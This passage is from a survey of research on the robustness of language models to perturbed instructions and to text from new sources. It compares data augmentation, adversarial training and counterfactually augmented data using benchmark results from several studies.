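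They compared self-denoising with three other remedies:

- Ensembling has the LLM write several versions of the instruction and takes a majority vote over the answers.
- Representation alignment trains small added matrices so that a damaged instruction produces nearly the same internal numbers as the clean one.
- Perplexity smoothing replaces important words with alternatives that make the instruction more probable as ordinary text.

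A search program chose the test edits by trying many changes to each instruction and keeping those that lowered accuracy most. Some edits were typos ("Evaluane the sentiment"), and others replaced words with similar ones ("Estimating the emotion"). The table shows the proportion of accuracy lost, averaged over Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large and the three tasks.

| Remedy | Loss from typos | Loss from replaced words | Average improvement |
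|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Perplexity smoothing | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Ensembling | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Representation alignment | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Self-denoising | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Iterative self-denoising | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Iterative, with a fine-tuned repairer | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Without fine-tuning, the repairer recovered about four-fifths of the performance lost to typos. Replaced words were harder to repair, because a phrase like "Estimating the emotion" makes sense and has no visible error to correct. Fine-tuning the repairer on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts helped with replaced words but made typo repair somewhat worse. Some of those pairs came from PromptBench, the library that also supplied the test instructions, so the fine-tuned version may have benefited from familiar material.

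Agrawal and colleagues did not include ordinary augmentation, in which the LLM would train on the tasks themselves with damaged instructions, so their ranking does not show whether repair beats it. Repair does have a practical advantage for instructions, because a developer can repair an instruction once and use it for thousands of inputs. Repairing the inputs would require at least one extra LLM call for each, and could introduce errors by changing an unusual name or a dialect form that was already correct.

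## Does augmentation help when the text comes from a new source?

Augmentation has rarely made a model much more accurate on text from a new source. On BOSS, the benchmark that tests this most directly, adding noise to word embeddings raised out-of-distribution scores by less than a point on average, and randomly editing words lowered them more often than it raised them. Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust?*, reached a more favourable conclusion, but their gains from augmented text came on challenge sets, and they found none when questions came from new sources.

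### The design of BOSS

BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets, for a total of 20 datasets. The tasks are sentiment analysis, toxicity detection, NLI, named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text) and SQuAD-style question answering. Yuan and colleagues chose the datasets for each task in three steps.

1. They looked for a large and varied training set, so that a model would have had enough practice at the task. Among the candidates, only Civil Comments had more than 10,000 examples of each class. It also covers six subtypes of toxicity and 24 targeted identities.
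2. They looked for test sets unlike the training set and unlike each other. They dropped AbuseAnalyzer and OLID, whose similarity to Civil Comments was 79.6 and 76.2 out of 100. HSOL and Implicit Hate both consist of tweets, so they kept only Implicit Hate, in which the toxicity is harder to spot.
3. They trained a model on Civil Comments and kept the test sets on which its accuracy fell most. It scored 87.2% on Civil Comments and 80.4% on posts from a white supremacist forum, so they dropped the forum posts. On each of the remaining three sets it scored below 69%.

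One of those three, AdvCivil, breaks the second rule. Yuan and colleagues found no adversarial test set for toxicity, so they made one by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments. Its similarity to the training set is 95.2. AdvCivil therefore tests robustness to perturbations, although BOSS counts it with the new sources. ANLI, AdversarialQA and the sentiment set DynaSent contain new text, but their creators selected or wrote much of it to be hard for models.

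### EDA and FreeLB

Yuan and colleagues tested two methods that change the training inputs. The first, Easy Data Augmentation (EDA), makes extra copies of a text with four kinds of random edit. For example, EDA could make edited copies of the invented review "The plot is slow but the acting is superb", which has the label "positive".

- Synonym replacement might change "superb" to "excellent".
- Random insertion puts a synonym of one of the words at a random position, as in "The plot is slow but excellent the acting is superb".
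- Random swap exchanges two words, which could produce "The plot is superb but the acting is slow".
- Random deletion removes words, perhaps leaving "The plot is slow but the acting is".

Every copy keeps the original label, and EDA does not check whether that label is still correct. The deletion in this example removes the review's only praise. The developer sets the share of words to edit, often 5% or 10%, and the number of copies per text.

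FreeLB leaves the words alone and adds noise to their embeddings. It is a form of the adversarial training described above, with several small steps in place of one large one. For each batch of examples, the training program starts with a little random noise δ₀ and repeatedly moves it in the direction that raises the loss:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + η · gₜ / ‖gₜ‖)

Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise, η is the step size, and Π shrinks the noise whenever it exceeds a set limit. At each of the K steps, FreeLB also computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights, and after the last step it updates the weights once using the average of these gradients. The model thus learns from K noisy versions of each example, which takes roughly K times the computation of ordinary training. The noisy embeddings usually don't correspond to real words, so FreeLB doesn't expose the model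 to the vocabulary or subjects of a new source.

### Results on BOSS

For named entities, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder-only model DeBERTa-base. For the other tasks they used T5, which reads a text with an encoder and writes its answer with a decoder. The first version of the paper describes the model as T5-base, but its plain scores exactly match those given elsewhere in the paper for T5-large, so they probably used T5-large. The table gives accuracy in percent for the first three tasks and F1 for the last two. The first row for each task is the ID test.

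| Task | Test set | Kind of text | Plain | EDA | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (ID) | Product reviews | 90.94 | 91.66 | 91.39 |
| | DynaSent | Sentences that are hard for models | 47.38 | 46.39 | 47.94 |
| | SemEval | Tweets | 49.90 | 48.02 | 47.88 |
| | SST | Movie reviews | 75.16 | 75.82 | 76.66 |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments (ID) | Online comments | 87.15 | – | 85.63 |
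| | AdvCivil | Perturbed Civil Comments | 57.47 | – | 63.55 |
| | Implicit Hate | Tweets | 63.77 | – | 62.22 |
| | ToxiGen | Machine-written statements | 68.83 | – | 67.98 |
| NLI | MNLI (ID) | Several genres | 89.40 | 65.57 | 89.83 |
| | ANLI | Hypotheses written to fool models | 36.19 | 34.50 | 36.13 |
| | ContractNLI | Contracts | 37.06 | 46.25 | 40.94 |
| | WANLI | Machine-written pairs, checked by people | 63.32 | 46.40 | 63.58 |
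| Named entities | Few-NERD (ID) | Wikipedia | 79.89 | – | 80.08 |
| | CoNLL | News | 69.10 | – | 66.66 |
| | E-NER | Legal text | 48.01 | – | 50.84 |
| | WNUT | Social media | 45.45 | – | 47.77 |
| Question answering | SQuAD (ID) | Wikipedia | 93.14 | – | 93.51 |
| | AdversarialQA | Questions written to fool models | 51.19 | – | 51.07 |
| | NewsQA | News | 63.77 | – | 65.03 |
| | SearchQA | Web search results | 37.47 | – | 39.57 |

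FreeLB beat plain fine-tuning on 13 of the 20 datasets, and it was the only method to do so on more than half. It did better on nine of the 15 OOD sets, with an average gain of 0.9 points across all 15. Its largest gain, 6.1 points, came on AdvCivil, the test set made from perturbed training-source text. That gain is uncertain because it amounts to about 50 of 823 comments, and because Yuan and colleagues report the plain model's accuracy on AdvCivil as 57.5% in one part of the paper and 50.7% in another, a difference larger than the gain itself. Without AdvCivil, the average OOD gain is 0.5 points. FreeLB also raised ID scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points on four of the five tasks, so some of the remaining gain may reflect slightly better skill at the task rather than effective robustness.

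EDA has usable results for only two tasks. Yuan and colleagues did not apply it to named entity recognition or question answering, and their toxicity scores with EDA match those without it to two decimal places on all four datasets, which is almost certainly an error. EDA lowered accuracy on four of the six remaining OOD sets.

One of the two exceptions is the largest gain in the table, from 37.06% to 46.25% on ContractNLI. But the same model lost 23.8 points on MNLI, its own training source, and 16.9 on WANLI. Two larger models that Yuan and colleagues had not fine-tuned, T5-3B and T0-3B, both scored 46.29% on ContractNLI when given only an instruction. Their identical scores suggest that each model chose the same label for nearly every item. The model trained with EDA may have done much the same, in which case the gain is weak evidence of how well it read contracts.

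A drop this large is also unusual for EDA. ID accuracy fell by only 2.4 points when Gokhale and colleagues applied it to another NLI dataset. Something specific to the BOSS run, such as the number of edits, probably made the drop larger, so the NLI figures are poor evidence for or against EDA in general. The sentiment figures look more typical, with EDA changing OOD accuracy by −1.0, −1.9 and +0.7 points.

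The other three methods in the test leave the training texts unchanged. Focal loss gives more weight to examples the model still finds hard, and label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less than fully confident. They lowered the average score on the 15 OOD sets by 0.4 and 0.2 points, respectively. The third method trains the main model together with a weaker one that learns the spurious features, and it lowered accuracy on every dataset Yuan and colleagues tried except SemEval. Yuan and colleagues conclude that plain fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. Awadalla and colleagues also found no benefit from robustness training in question answering.

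### Challenge sets and new sources

Gokhale and colleagues concluded that more data, from either additional datasets or augmentation, improves both OOD accuracy and robustness to adversarial edits. They compared five ways of training on each of three tasks: NLI, question answering and handwritten digit recognition. For NLI they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI, a dataset based on image captions, and for question answering they fine-tuned BERT on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. In both text tasks, EDA doubled the number of training examples. For question answering they describe applying EDA to the questions only, although their overview of methods lists a question generator instead. The table gives accuracy in percent for NLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers for question answering.

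| Training | NLI, ID | NLI, challenge sets | Question answering, ID | Question answering, six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 89.6 | 61.7 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| With other real datasets | 87.8 | 63.3 | 65.1 | 42.7 |
| With EDA | 87.2 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 32.4 |
| Debiasing | 81.8 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 34.3 |
| On a filtered 10% of the data | 62.6 | 65.8 | 49.6 | 21.4 |

The choice of test set explains most of the disagreement with BOSS. The NLI tests are challenge sets that probe weaknesses such as negation, spelling errors and word overlap. EDA raised the average over ten categories by 1.4 points, and almost all of that came from the three categories of HANS, where word overlap misleads the model. Accuracy on those categories rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points, but the model still got about 70% of the items wrong in two of them. EDA lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the part of the stress test that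 adds distracting phrases and by 0.6 points on the part that adds misspellings. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) warns that challenge sets may not reflect typical domain shifts, such as a change of genre, and recommends that researchers state which kind of shift they mean.

The question-answering tests, which include biomedical questions, school textbooks and questions about film plots, are closer to a natural shift. On these, EDA lowered the average by half a point and helped on only one of the six datasets, RACE, a set of English exams. Gokhale and colleagues call this result an anomaly in a general trend, but it comes from their only test of text augmentation on a broad range of new sources, and it agrees with the BOSS results. Their other evidence for augmentation comes from the digit images, where a different method, based on adversarial perturbations,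 raised OOD accuracy from 46.0% to 53.2%.

A difference in data volume cannot account for the disagreement. Doubling the question-answering data with EDA brought no gain, while adding five real datasets brought 9.8 points. The real datasets also added many more examples than EDA, so the comparison doesn't fully separate quantity from variety. But they included news articles, trivia and web search results, whereas EDA only rearranged questions already in the training data. More data doesn't reliably raise scores on the NLI challenge sets either. The model trained on the least data did best on them, though it lost 27 points of ID accuracy.

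The type of task is at most a small part of the explanation. In question answering, EDA edits the question and leaves the passage unchanged, so the model gets no practice at finding answers in unfamiliar prose. In sentiment analysis, EDA edits the whole text, yet the BOSS results for sentiment are no better than those for question answering.

Gokhale and colleagues found that augmentation gave only narrow protection against adversarial edits, as in the studies of perturbed training data. EDA raised the NLI model's accuracy by 2.1 points on edits made with EDA and by 3.2 points on synonym substitutions, but lowered it by 3.6 points on character swaps. Average accuracy over six types of edit rose by just 0.3 points. In question answering, accuracy rose on every type of edit, by an average of 1.0 point.

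### How training-set size affects the gains

Augmentation could still raise OOD accuracy indirectly. Models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy too, so a method that helps a model learn the task from few examples should help somewhat on text from new sources. Several studies between 2020 and 2023 measured how much augmentation raises ID accuracy at different training-set sizes.

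Longpre, Wang and DuBois (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a similar pretrained model, XLNet, on six datasets in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* They used EDA with an added check that each synonym is the same part of speech as the word it replaces, so that "back" in "to back the government" could not become "rear". They also used back-translation, in which they translated each sentence into German and back into six English versions and kept the one that differed most from the original. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, that the better of the two methods produced. The full training sets had between 3,900 and 8,700 examples.

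| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (no pretraining) | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| CNN (no pretraining) | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

The figures for the two older kinds of network come from Wei and Zou, who introduced EDA in 2019 and tested it on partly different tasks. Those networks gained most when data were scarce. BERT gained about a point, much of it from MNLI, and the other two pretrained models gained almost nothing at any dataset size. Longpre and colleagues gave the two augmentation methods together twice as many tuning runs as plain training, which favoured augmentation. Plain training was still significantly better in 28% of the comparisons for RoBERTa.

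Longpre and colleagues suggest that pretraining already supplies what augmentation adds. XLNet and RoBERTa were pretrained on much more text than BERT and benefited less from augmentation. An LSTM needed augmentation to classify some movie reviews correctly that RoBERTa classified correctly without it. Many of these reviews contained unusual phrasing, such as "wanker goths are on the loose". A sample of 100 of them had 206 words that appeared nowhere else in the dataset, compared with 116 in 100 random reviews. Pretraining had presumably already taught RoBERTa to handle rare words.

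*On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance* (Okimura, Reid and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to 12 augmentation methods. According to the summary in *Effectiveness of Data Augmentation for Parameter Efficient Tuning with Limited Data* (Obadinma, Guo and Zhu, 2023), augmentation brought little benefit with thousands of training examples and some improvement with a few hundred.

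Obadinma and colleagues' own results are less encouraging, even for very small datasets. They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on four datasets of 250 to 554 examples and one of 2,500, using ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or prefix tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few vectors placed before the input at every layer. Across the 30 combinations of model, training method and dataset, EDA raised accuracy in three, left it unchanged in six and lowered it in 21. Fine-tuned BERT gained 3.1 points from EDA on the smallest dataset and lost 6.1 on the largest. Back-translation improved BERT in seven of 15 combinations, including a gain of 4.2 points with prefix tuning on the smallest dataset. It improved RoBERTa in only one, by 0.9 points on the sentiment dataset. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since the sentiment test had only 100 sentences and Obadinma and colleagues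 reported each model's best score during training.

A few hundred examples may therefore be necessary for a clear gain, but they don't guarantee one, and the model matters at least as much. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification on Small Datasets through Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning* (2026) similarly found that EDA helped simple classifiers that rely on surface features more than it helped BERT. BERT benefited most when a language model chose replacement words that fit the context. Back-translation added very little variety because its sentences were almost identical to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.9999 out of 1.

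### Newer encoders and dialect text

Encoders newer than BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019) can still gain a little from more elaborate augmentation. *ToxiGAN* (2026) uses an LLM to guide a program that generates toxic training examples. On WZ, a toxicity dataset, adding these examples raised macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) from 77.8 to 79.0 for ModernBERT and from 78.6 to 80.2 for DeBERTa-v3, averaged over five runs. These experiments did not measure accuracy on text from a new source.

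Longpre and colleagues expected augmentation to help under distribution shift only when the new domain was rare in the pretraining data. Dialects meet that condition better than news or product reviews, because most text on the web is in a standard variety. Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, tested whether perturbed text can prepare a model for dialects of German, Italian and Arabic. They continued pretraining Llama-2-7B on unlabelled web text in the standard varieties, with half of the documents perturbed, rather than augmenting labelled data. They then froze the model, trained a simple classifier on its internal representations of standard-variety examples, and tested the classifier on dialect.

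The study compared four kinds of perturbation with further pretraining on clean text. Scores improved in 43 of 45 comparisons with the original model, by an average of 3.0 points overall. Most of this gain did not require perturbation, since clean text alone raised the average dialect score by 2.8 points across the nine combinations of language and task. Only random character edits did better, raising it by 4.3 points, while the other three perturbations raised it by 2.2 to 2.8.

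Training on text with character edits beat training on clean text by 3.8 points on average in German and 0.7 points in Italian, but had no advantage in Arabic. Srivastava and Chiang note that the German dialects in their data differ from the standard largely in spelling, while the Italian and especially the Arabic dialects also differ in vocabulary. In South Tyrolean, for instance, a request to set an alarm for ten in the morning reads "stell an Wecker af 10 in der friah", which is close to standard German with several letters changed. In identifying what a user wanted, accuracy on Swiss German was 53.0% for the original model, 51.9% after training on clean text and 60.0% after training with character edits. Accuracy on standard German was 95.5% after either kind of training.

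One of the four perturbations imitated regular sound differences between a standard language and its dialects, but it did no better than random typos, with an average gain of 2.7 points. With a second model, Qwen2-7B, Srivastava and Chiang compared only clean text and character edits. Character edits again gave the best dialect results overall, but the original model did better than either on named entities in German and Arabic.

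## Do counterfactual edits teach a model to rely on the right features?

Counterfactual edits only partly teach a model to rely on the right features. Edits that change the correct label make a model rely less on some spurious features, and in sentiment analysis they have raised accuracy on text from new sources. In the best-controlled NLI test, they were no more useful than the same number of ordinary examples. They also strengthened a spurious correlation that researchers had hoped they would break.

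Unlike EDA and FreeLB, which keep the original label, counterfactually augmented data (CAD) pair each training text with a slightly edited copy that has a different correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) introduced the method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* and paid crowd workers to write the edits. One movie review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, which made the review positive. In one NLI pair, the premise described some students inside a lecture hall, and the hypothesis was "Students are indoors." A worker changed the location to a soccer field, so the premise contradicted the hypothesis.

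### The argument for CAD

Simple classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "horror" as one of the most negative words, although it describes a genre and not an opinion. The workers had instructions to make no unnecessary changes, so they left it in place. Suppose 100 training reviews contain "horror" and 80 of them are negative. The edited copies add another 100 reviews with the word, and 80 of these are positive. "Horror" now appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. The workers can correct this imbalance without knowing about it, because they only need to know what makes a review positive or negative.

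Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, later set out the causal reasoning in a small linear model. A hidden background factor z, such as the type of film, influences both x₁, the wording that decides the label, and x₂, wording that merely tends to accompany it. With every coefficient set to 1, the model is:

x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃

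The u terms are independent noise with variance 1, as is z. If x₁ is measured exactly, a regression gives it a weight of 1 and x₂ a weight of 0. If x₁ is measured with added noise of variance 1, the weights become 0.6 and 0.2. The spurious feature x₂ is now useful because it carries information about z, and therefore about x₁. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on limited data represents the deciding words imperfectly, which has much the same effect as measurement noise. An editor who rewrites x₁ without changing the background breaks the link between x₁ and z. The weight on x₂ then falls to 0, even if x₁ is still measured with noise.

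They tested this account by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words are the ones that cause the label, replacing them should lower accuracy most on text from a new source, while replacing the other words should lower it only a little or even raise it. For a support vector machine (SVM), a simple linear classifier, replacing the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb and raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT's results fit the account less well. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were replaced, but it also fell by 13.6 points when the unedited words were replaced. Some of the words that the workers left alone were evidently useful to BERT on the new source too.

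### The first results

The original study compared training sets of equal size, so the extra examples that CAD add can't explain a difference in accuracy. One set had 3,400 ordinary IMDb reviews, and the other had 1,700 ordinary reviews plus an edited copy of each. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Ordinary reviews | Original and edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb, original | 90.2 | 88.5 |
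| IMDb, edited | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Accuracy rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points on the three new sources but fell by 1.7 on the original one, so the gain cannot come from greater skill at the original task. In the later paper, which used test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, BERT also gained 3.3 points on Amazon, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp.

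The later paper also tested four programs that rewrite positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive. BERT did worse with their output than with the workers' edits on all three new sources. On Amazon reviews, it did worse with any one program's output than with ordinary reviews alone.

For NLI, workers rewrote the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, which gave four edited versions of every pair. BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs scored 77.8% on the ordinary test and 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise. With the same amount of CAD, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. The edits also weakened the cues in the hypotheses that let a model guess the answer without the premise. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on CAD. Always choosing the most common label would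 score 34.7%. But the edited test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, and the study included no NLI test from a new source.

### Inference examples from new sources

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) ran that test in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three training sets and tested it on MNLI, whose premises come from ten varied sources. The first set contained the 1,700 original SNLI pairs that the workers had edited. The second added the edited versions, for 8,300 pairs in all. The third contained 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, which they sampled five times to allow for chance.

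Adding the edited pairs to the original 1,700 raised accuracy on MNLI, but no higher than training on 8,300 ordinary pairs did. The two larger training sets also gave similar results on most challenge sets. The exception was the challenge set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, where the model trained on both the original and edited pairs did worse than the model trained on the originals alone.

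Edited pairs contain less variety because each copy repeats most of its source. The original pairs had 21,500 distinct four-word sequences, the CAD had 42,500 and the ordinary set of equal size had 60,200. Edited pairs also may not be cheaper to collect. Huang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Bowman and colleagues in which crowd workers took about as long to edit an example as to write a new one. They conclude that there is no obvious value in paying crowd workers for edited training data under the usual procedure. They also cite similar results from Khashabi and colleagues on reading comprehension.

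### Joshi and He's toy model

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains the disappointing results with a model small enough to solve by hand. In the paper's example, the premise describes a lady next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, and entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can change the label by replacing either "eating" with "drinking" or "two" with "three". The verb and the number are both robust features, meaning that their relation to the label is the same in every source of text.

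In a simplified version of the model, each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and three numerical features: the verb, the number and one spurious feature.

1. Each feature equals y · μ plus random noise of variance 1, where μ is the feature's strength. In this example μ is 0.6 for the verb, 0.8 for the number and 1.0 for the spurious feature.
2. A linear learner chooses the weights w that minimise its squared error, which are w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, y). The covariance of each feature with the label is its μ. All three features therefore get some weight, and with these strengths the solution is w = μ / 3.
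3. The editor takes an example, shifts the chosen features by −2yμ, which moves them to the average for the opposite label, and reverses the label.
4. A feature that the editor leaves alone now appears twice with the same value, once with each label. Its covariance with the label is 0, and so is its weight.

CAD remove the spurious feature through step 4. They remove an unedited robust feature in the same way, because nothing in the data distinguishes the two. The table shows the resulting weights. Its last column gives the average squared difference from an ideal learner's outputs on test data where the spurious feature is no longer related to the label.

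| Training data | Verb | Number | Spurious feature | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to verb and number together | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to the verb only | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Edits to the number only | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.11 |

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) work perfectly if the editor changes every robust feature. If the editor changes only the verb, the learner ignores the number and ends up further from the ideal than if it had been trained without edits. CAD still help if the editor changes only the number, which is the stronger cue.

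Joshi and He state that edits that change only some of the robust features do worse than no edits when the squared strength of the edited features is below about 0.77, on a scale where all robust features total 1. Their proof treats edited and unedited robust features as uncorrelated in the test data, although both vary with the label. Correcting this lowers the threshold to 0.5, which fits the figures in the table. The correction doesn't change their main point that editing too few of the robust features can be worse than not editing at all.

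### Transfer between types of edit

To see whether real models behave this way, Joshi and He sorted the workers' NLI edits into six types: replacing single words, replacing phrases, inserting words, deleting words, changing numbers and changing negations. For each of the three most common types, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of that type. They tested each model on all six types and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives the difference in percentage points, first for their main experiment and then for a repetition with five different samples of training data.

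| Trained on | Same type, main | Other five types, main | Same type, five samples | Other five types, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | +4.5 | −4.7 | +6.8 | +2.5 |
| Inserted words | +4.4 | −6.4 | +7.6 | −2.2 |
| Replaced phrases | −1.5 | +0.5 | +1.6 | +3.3 |

Joshi and He conclude that models do well on the type of edit they trained on and can do worse than the baseline on others. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends heavily on the sample. In the main experiment, accuracy fell in 11 of the 15 cases where the model was tested on a type of edit it hadn't trained on. In a repetition across five samples, it fell in only four cases, all for models trained on insertions. The clearest harm was to negation, where training on insertions lowered accuracy by 14 points in the main experiment and 9 in the repetition, though the test set had only 80 examples.

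Transfer was better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edits of one type, and accuracy on other types rose in 10 of 12 combinations of training and test edit types. For example, training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.8% on edits that changed numbers. Some of this gain may come from practice with near-identical questions that have different answers, because the test questions were also edited pairs.

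Accuracy on text from a new source depended more on the variety of edits than on the amount of data. With the training set fixed at 1,400 NLI pairs, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. When they enlarged the set instead, CAD outperformed ordinary SNLI pairs only below about 2,000 examples. Adding more CAD for BoolQ worsened results on MultiRC, another reading-comprehension dataset. Better pretraining also reduced the benefit. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with CAD and 59.7% with ordinary pairs, whereas RoBERTa scored 70.0% and 73.8%. This agrees with the theoretical model, since edits that cover only a few robust features can do more harm to a network that already learns many of them from ordinary examples.

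### Spurious cues in the edits

The original argument holds only if the edits themselves introduce no shortcuts. But workers can often turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction by inserting "not". Contradiction was already the most common label among the original pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, and it became even more common when Joshi and He included the edited pairs. They then tested models on hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. Accuracy on the challenge set that Huang and colleagues had used was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training on CAD. On natural examples from MNLI, it was 63.3% and 55.7%, respectively.

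Something similar happened with word overlap. Among pairs whose premise contained more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, the share labelled entailment was higher in the CAD than in ordinary data. Small edits leave most words in place, so they easily produce such pairs. The effect on accuracy is harder to see, because both kinds of model scored below 10% on the HANS examples where overlap misleads.

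Workers' edits also leave more general traces. In the original study, BERT could distinguish edited reviews from unedited ones 77.3% of the time. This is harmless by itself when the edited reviews are balanced between positive and negative, but it suggests that they differ from the reviews people ordinarily write.

### More varied edits

If editors change too few features, one remedy is to let them change more. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. It used a language model to steer a review towards the opposite sentiment while keeping it similar to the original, which allowed larger and more natural changes. Training on the resulting data improved sentiment classification on both the original source and new ones, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits. However, looser editing may also change words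 unrelated to the label, which weakens the argument that spurious features will balance out.

Edits can also lack variety in a related method, where the editor changes a spurious feature and keeps the label. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider a classifier that should judge whether a review is helpful, whatever the reviewer's opinion of the product. An editor who reads a positive review will assume the reviewer liked the product and write a negative version. But the reviewer may have been sarcastic and disliked it, and in their example a sarcastic reviewer who likes a product writes in a neutral tone. The editor never writes that neutral version, so the classifier can still treat neutral reviews differently. They recommend giving editors every likely reading of a text rather than letting them assume the most likely one.

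### Added training constraints

Another answer is to keep the edits and change the training. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call the neglect of unedited robust features "myopia" and add two penalties to the usual loss:

L = L_P + α · L_IRM + β · L_OCD

L_P is the ordinary prediction loss, and α and β set the strength of the penalties. L_IRM treats the original and edited texts as separate environments. It multiplies the model's outputs by a dummy factor of 1 and measures how steeply the loss in each environment changes with that factor. The penalty is small only if the same model is close to optimal in both environments. The original texts still contain the robust features that editors ignored, so training on them as a separate environment should help preserve those features.

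For each pair, L_OCD splits the model's internal representation of each text into a part that affects the predicted label and an orthogonal part that does not. The penalty is the squared distance between the orthogonal parts of the original and edited texts. These parts should match, because the edit should have changed only what decides the label.

*Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the work, reports gains of 1.0 to 5.9 points. The table gives average accuracy on the new sources, which are either three sentiment datasets or the two halves of MNLI. The first column of scores is for models trained only on the original, unedited texts.

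| Task and edits | Model | Originals only | CAD | CAD with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, human edits | BERT | 85.4 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 91.6 | 93.0 |
| Sentiment, automatic edits (Yang and colleagues) | BERT | 85.4 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Sentiment, automatic edits (Wang and Culotta) | BERT | 85.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
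| NLI, human edits | BERT | 54.3 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| | RoBERTa | 67.9 | 71.0 | 72.7 |

The largest gain, 5.9 points, came where automatic edits had lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 8.7 points. Even with the penalties, RoBERTa remained 2.8 points below the version trained without edits. With human edits, BERT and RoBERTa gained between 1.2 and 1.7 points. These gains are small compared with the variation between experiments. BERT's gain on sentiment was 1.7 points in the longer paper but 1.1 in the shorter one, because the score for plain CAD differed by 0.6 points between the papers.

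The two papers also differ on whether plain CAD beat the same amount of ordinary data. It did not always do so in the shorter paper, but it generally did in the longer one, except with an older type of network on NLI. The longer paper's result conflicts with that of Huang and colleagues, who used the same human edits and also tested on MNLI. Differences between samples of ordinary data, like those in Joshi and He's experiments, could explain some of the disagreement.

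Fan and colleagues plausibly explain why CAD work better for sentiment analysis than for NLI. A few opinion words determine the sentiment of most reviews, so editors change most of the words that matter. An NLI label can depend on any noun, verb or number in the sentence, and each edit changes only one or two of them. Even for sentiment, RoBERTa trained on CAD had trouble with complex sentences. It narrowly classified a review beginning "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" as negative, while the model trained on the original reviews was 99% confident that it was positive. Minimal edits replace words such as "predictable" far more often than they change the structure around "but". With the added penalties, the CAD-trained model classified the review correctly.

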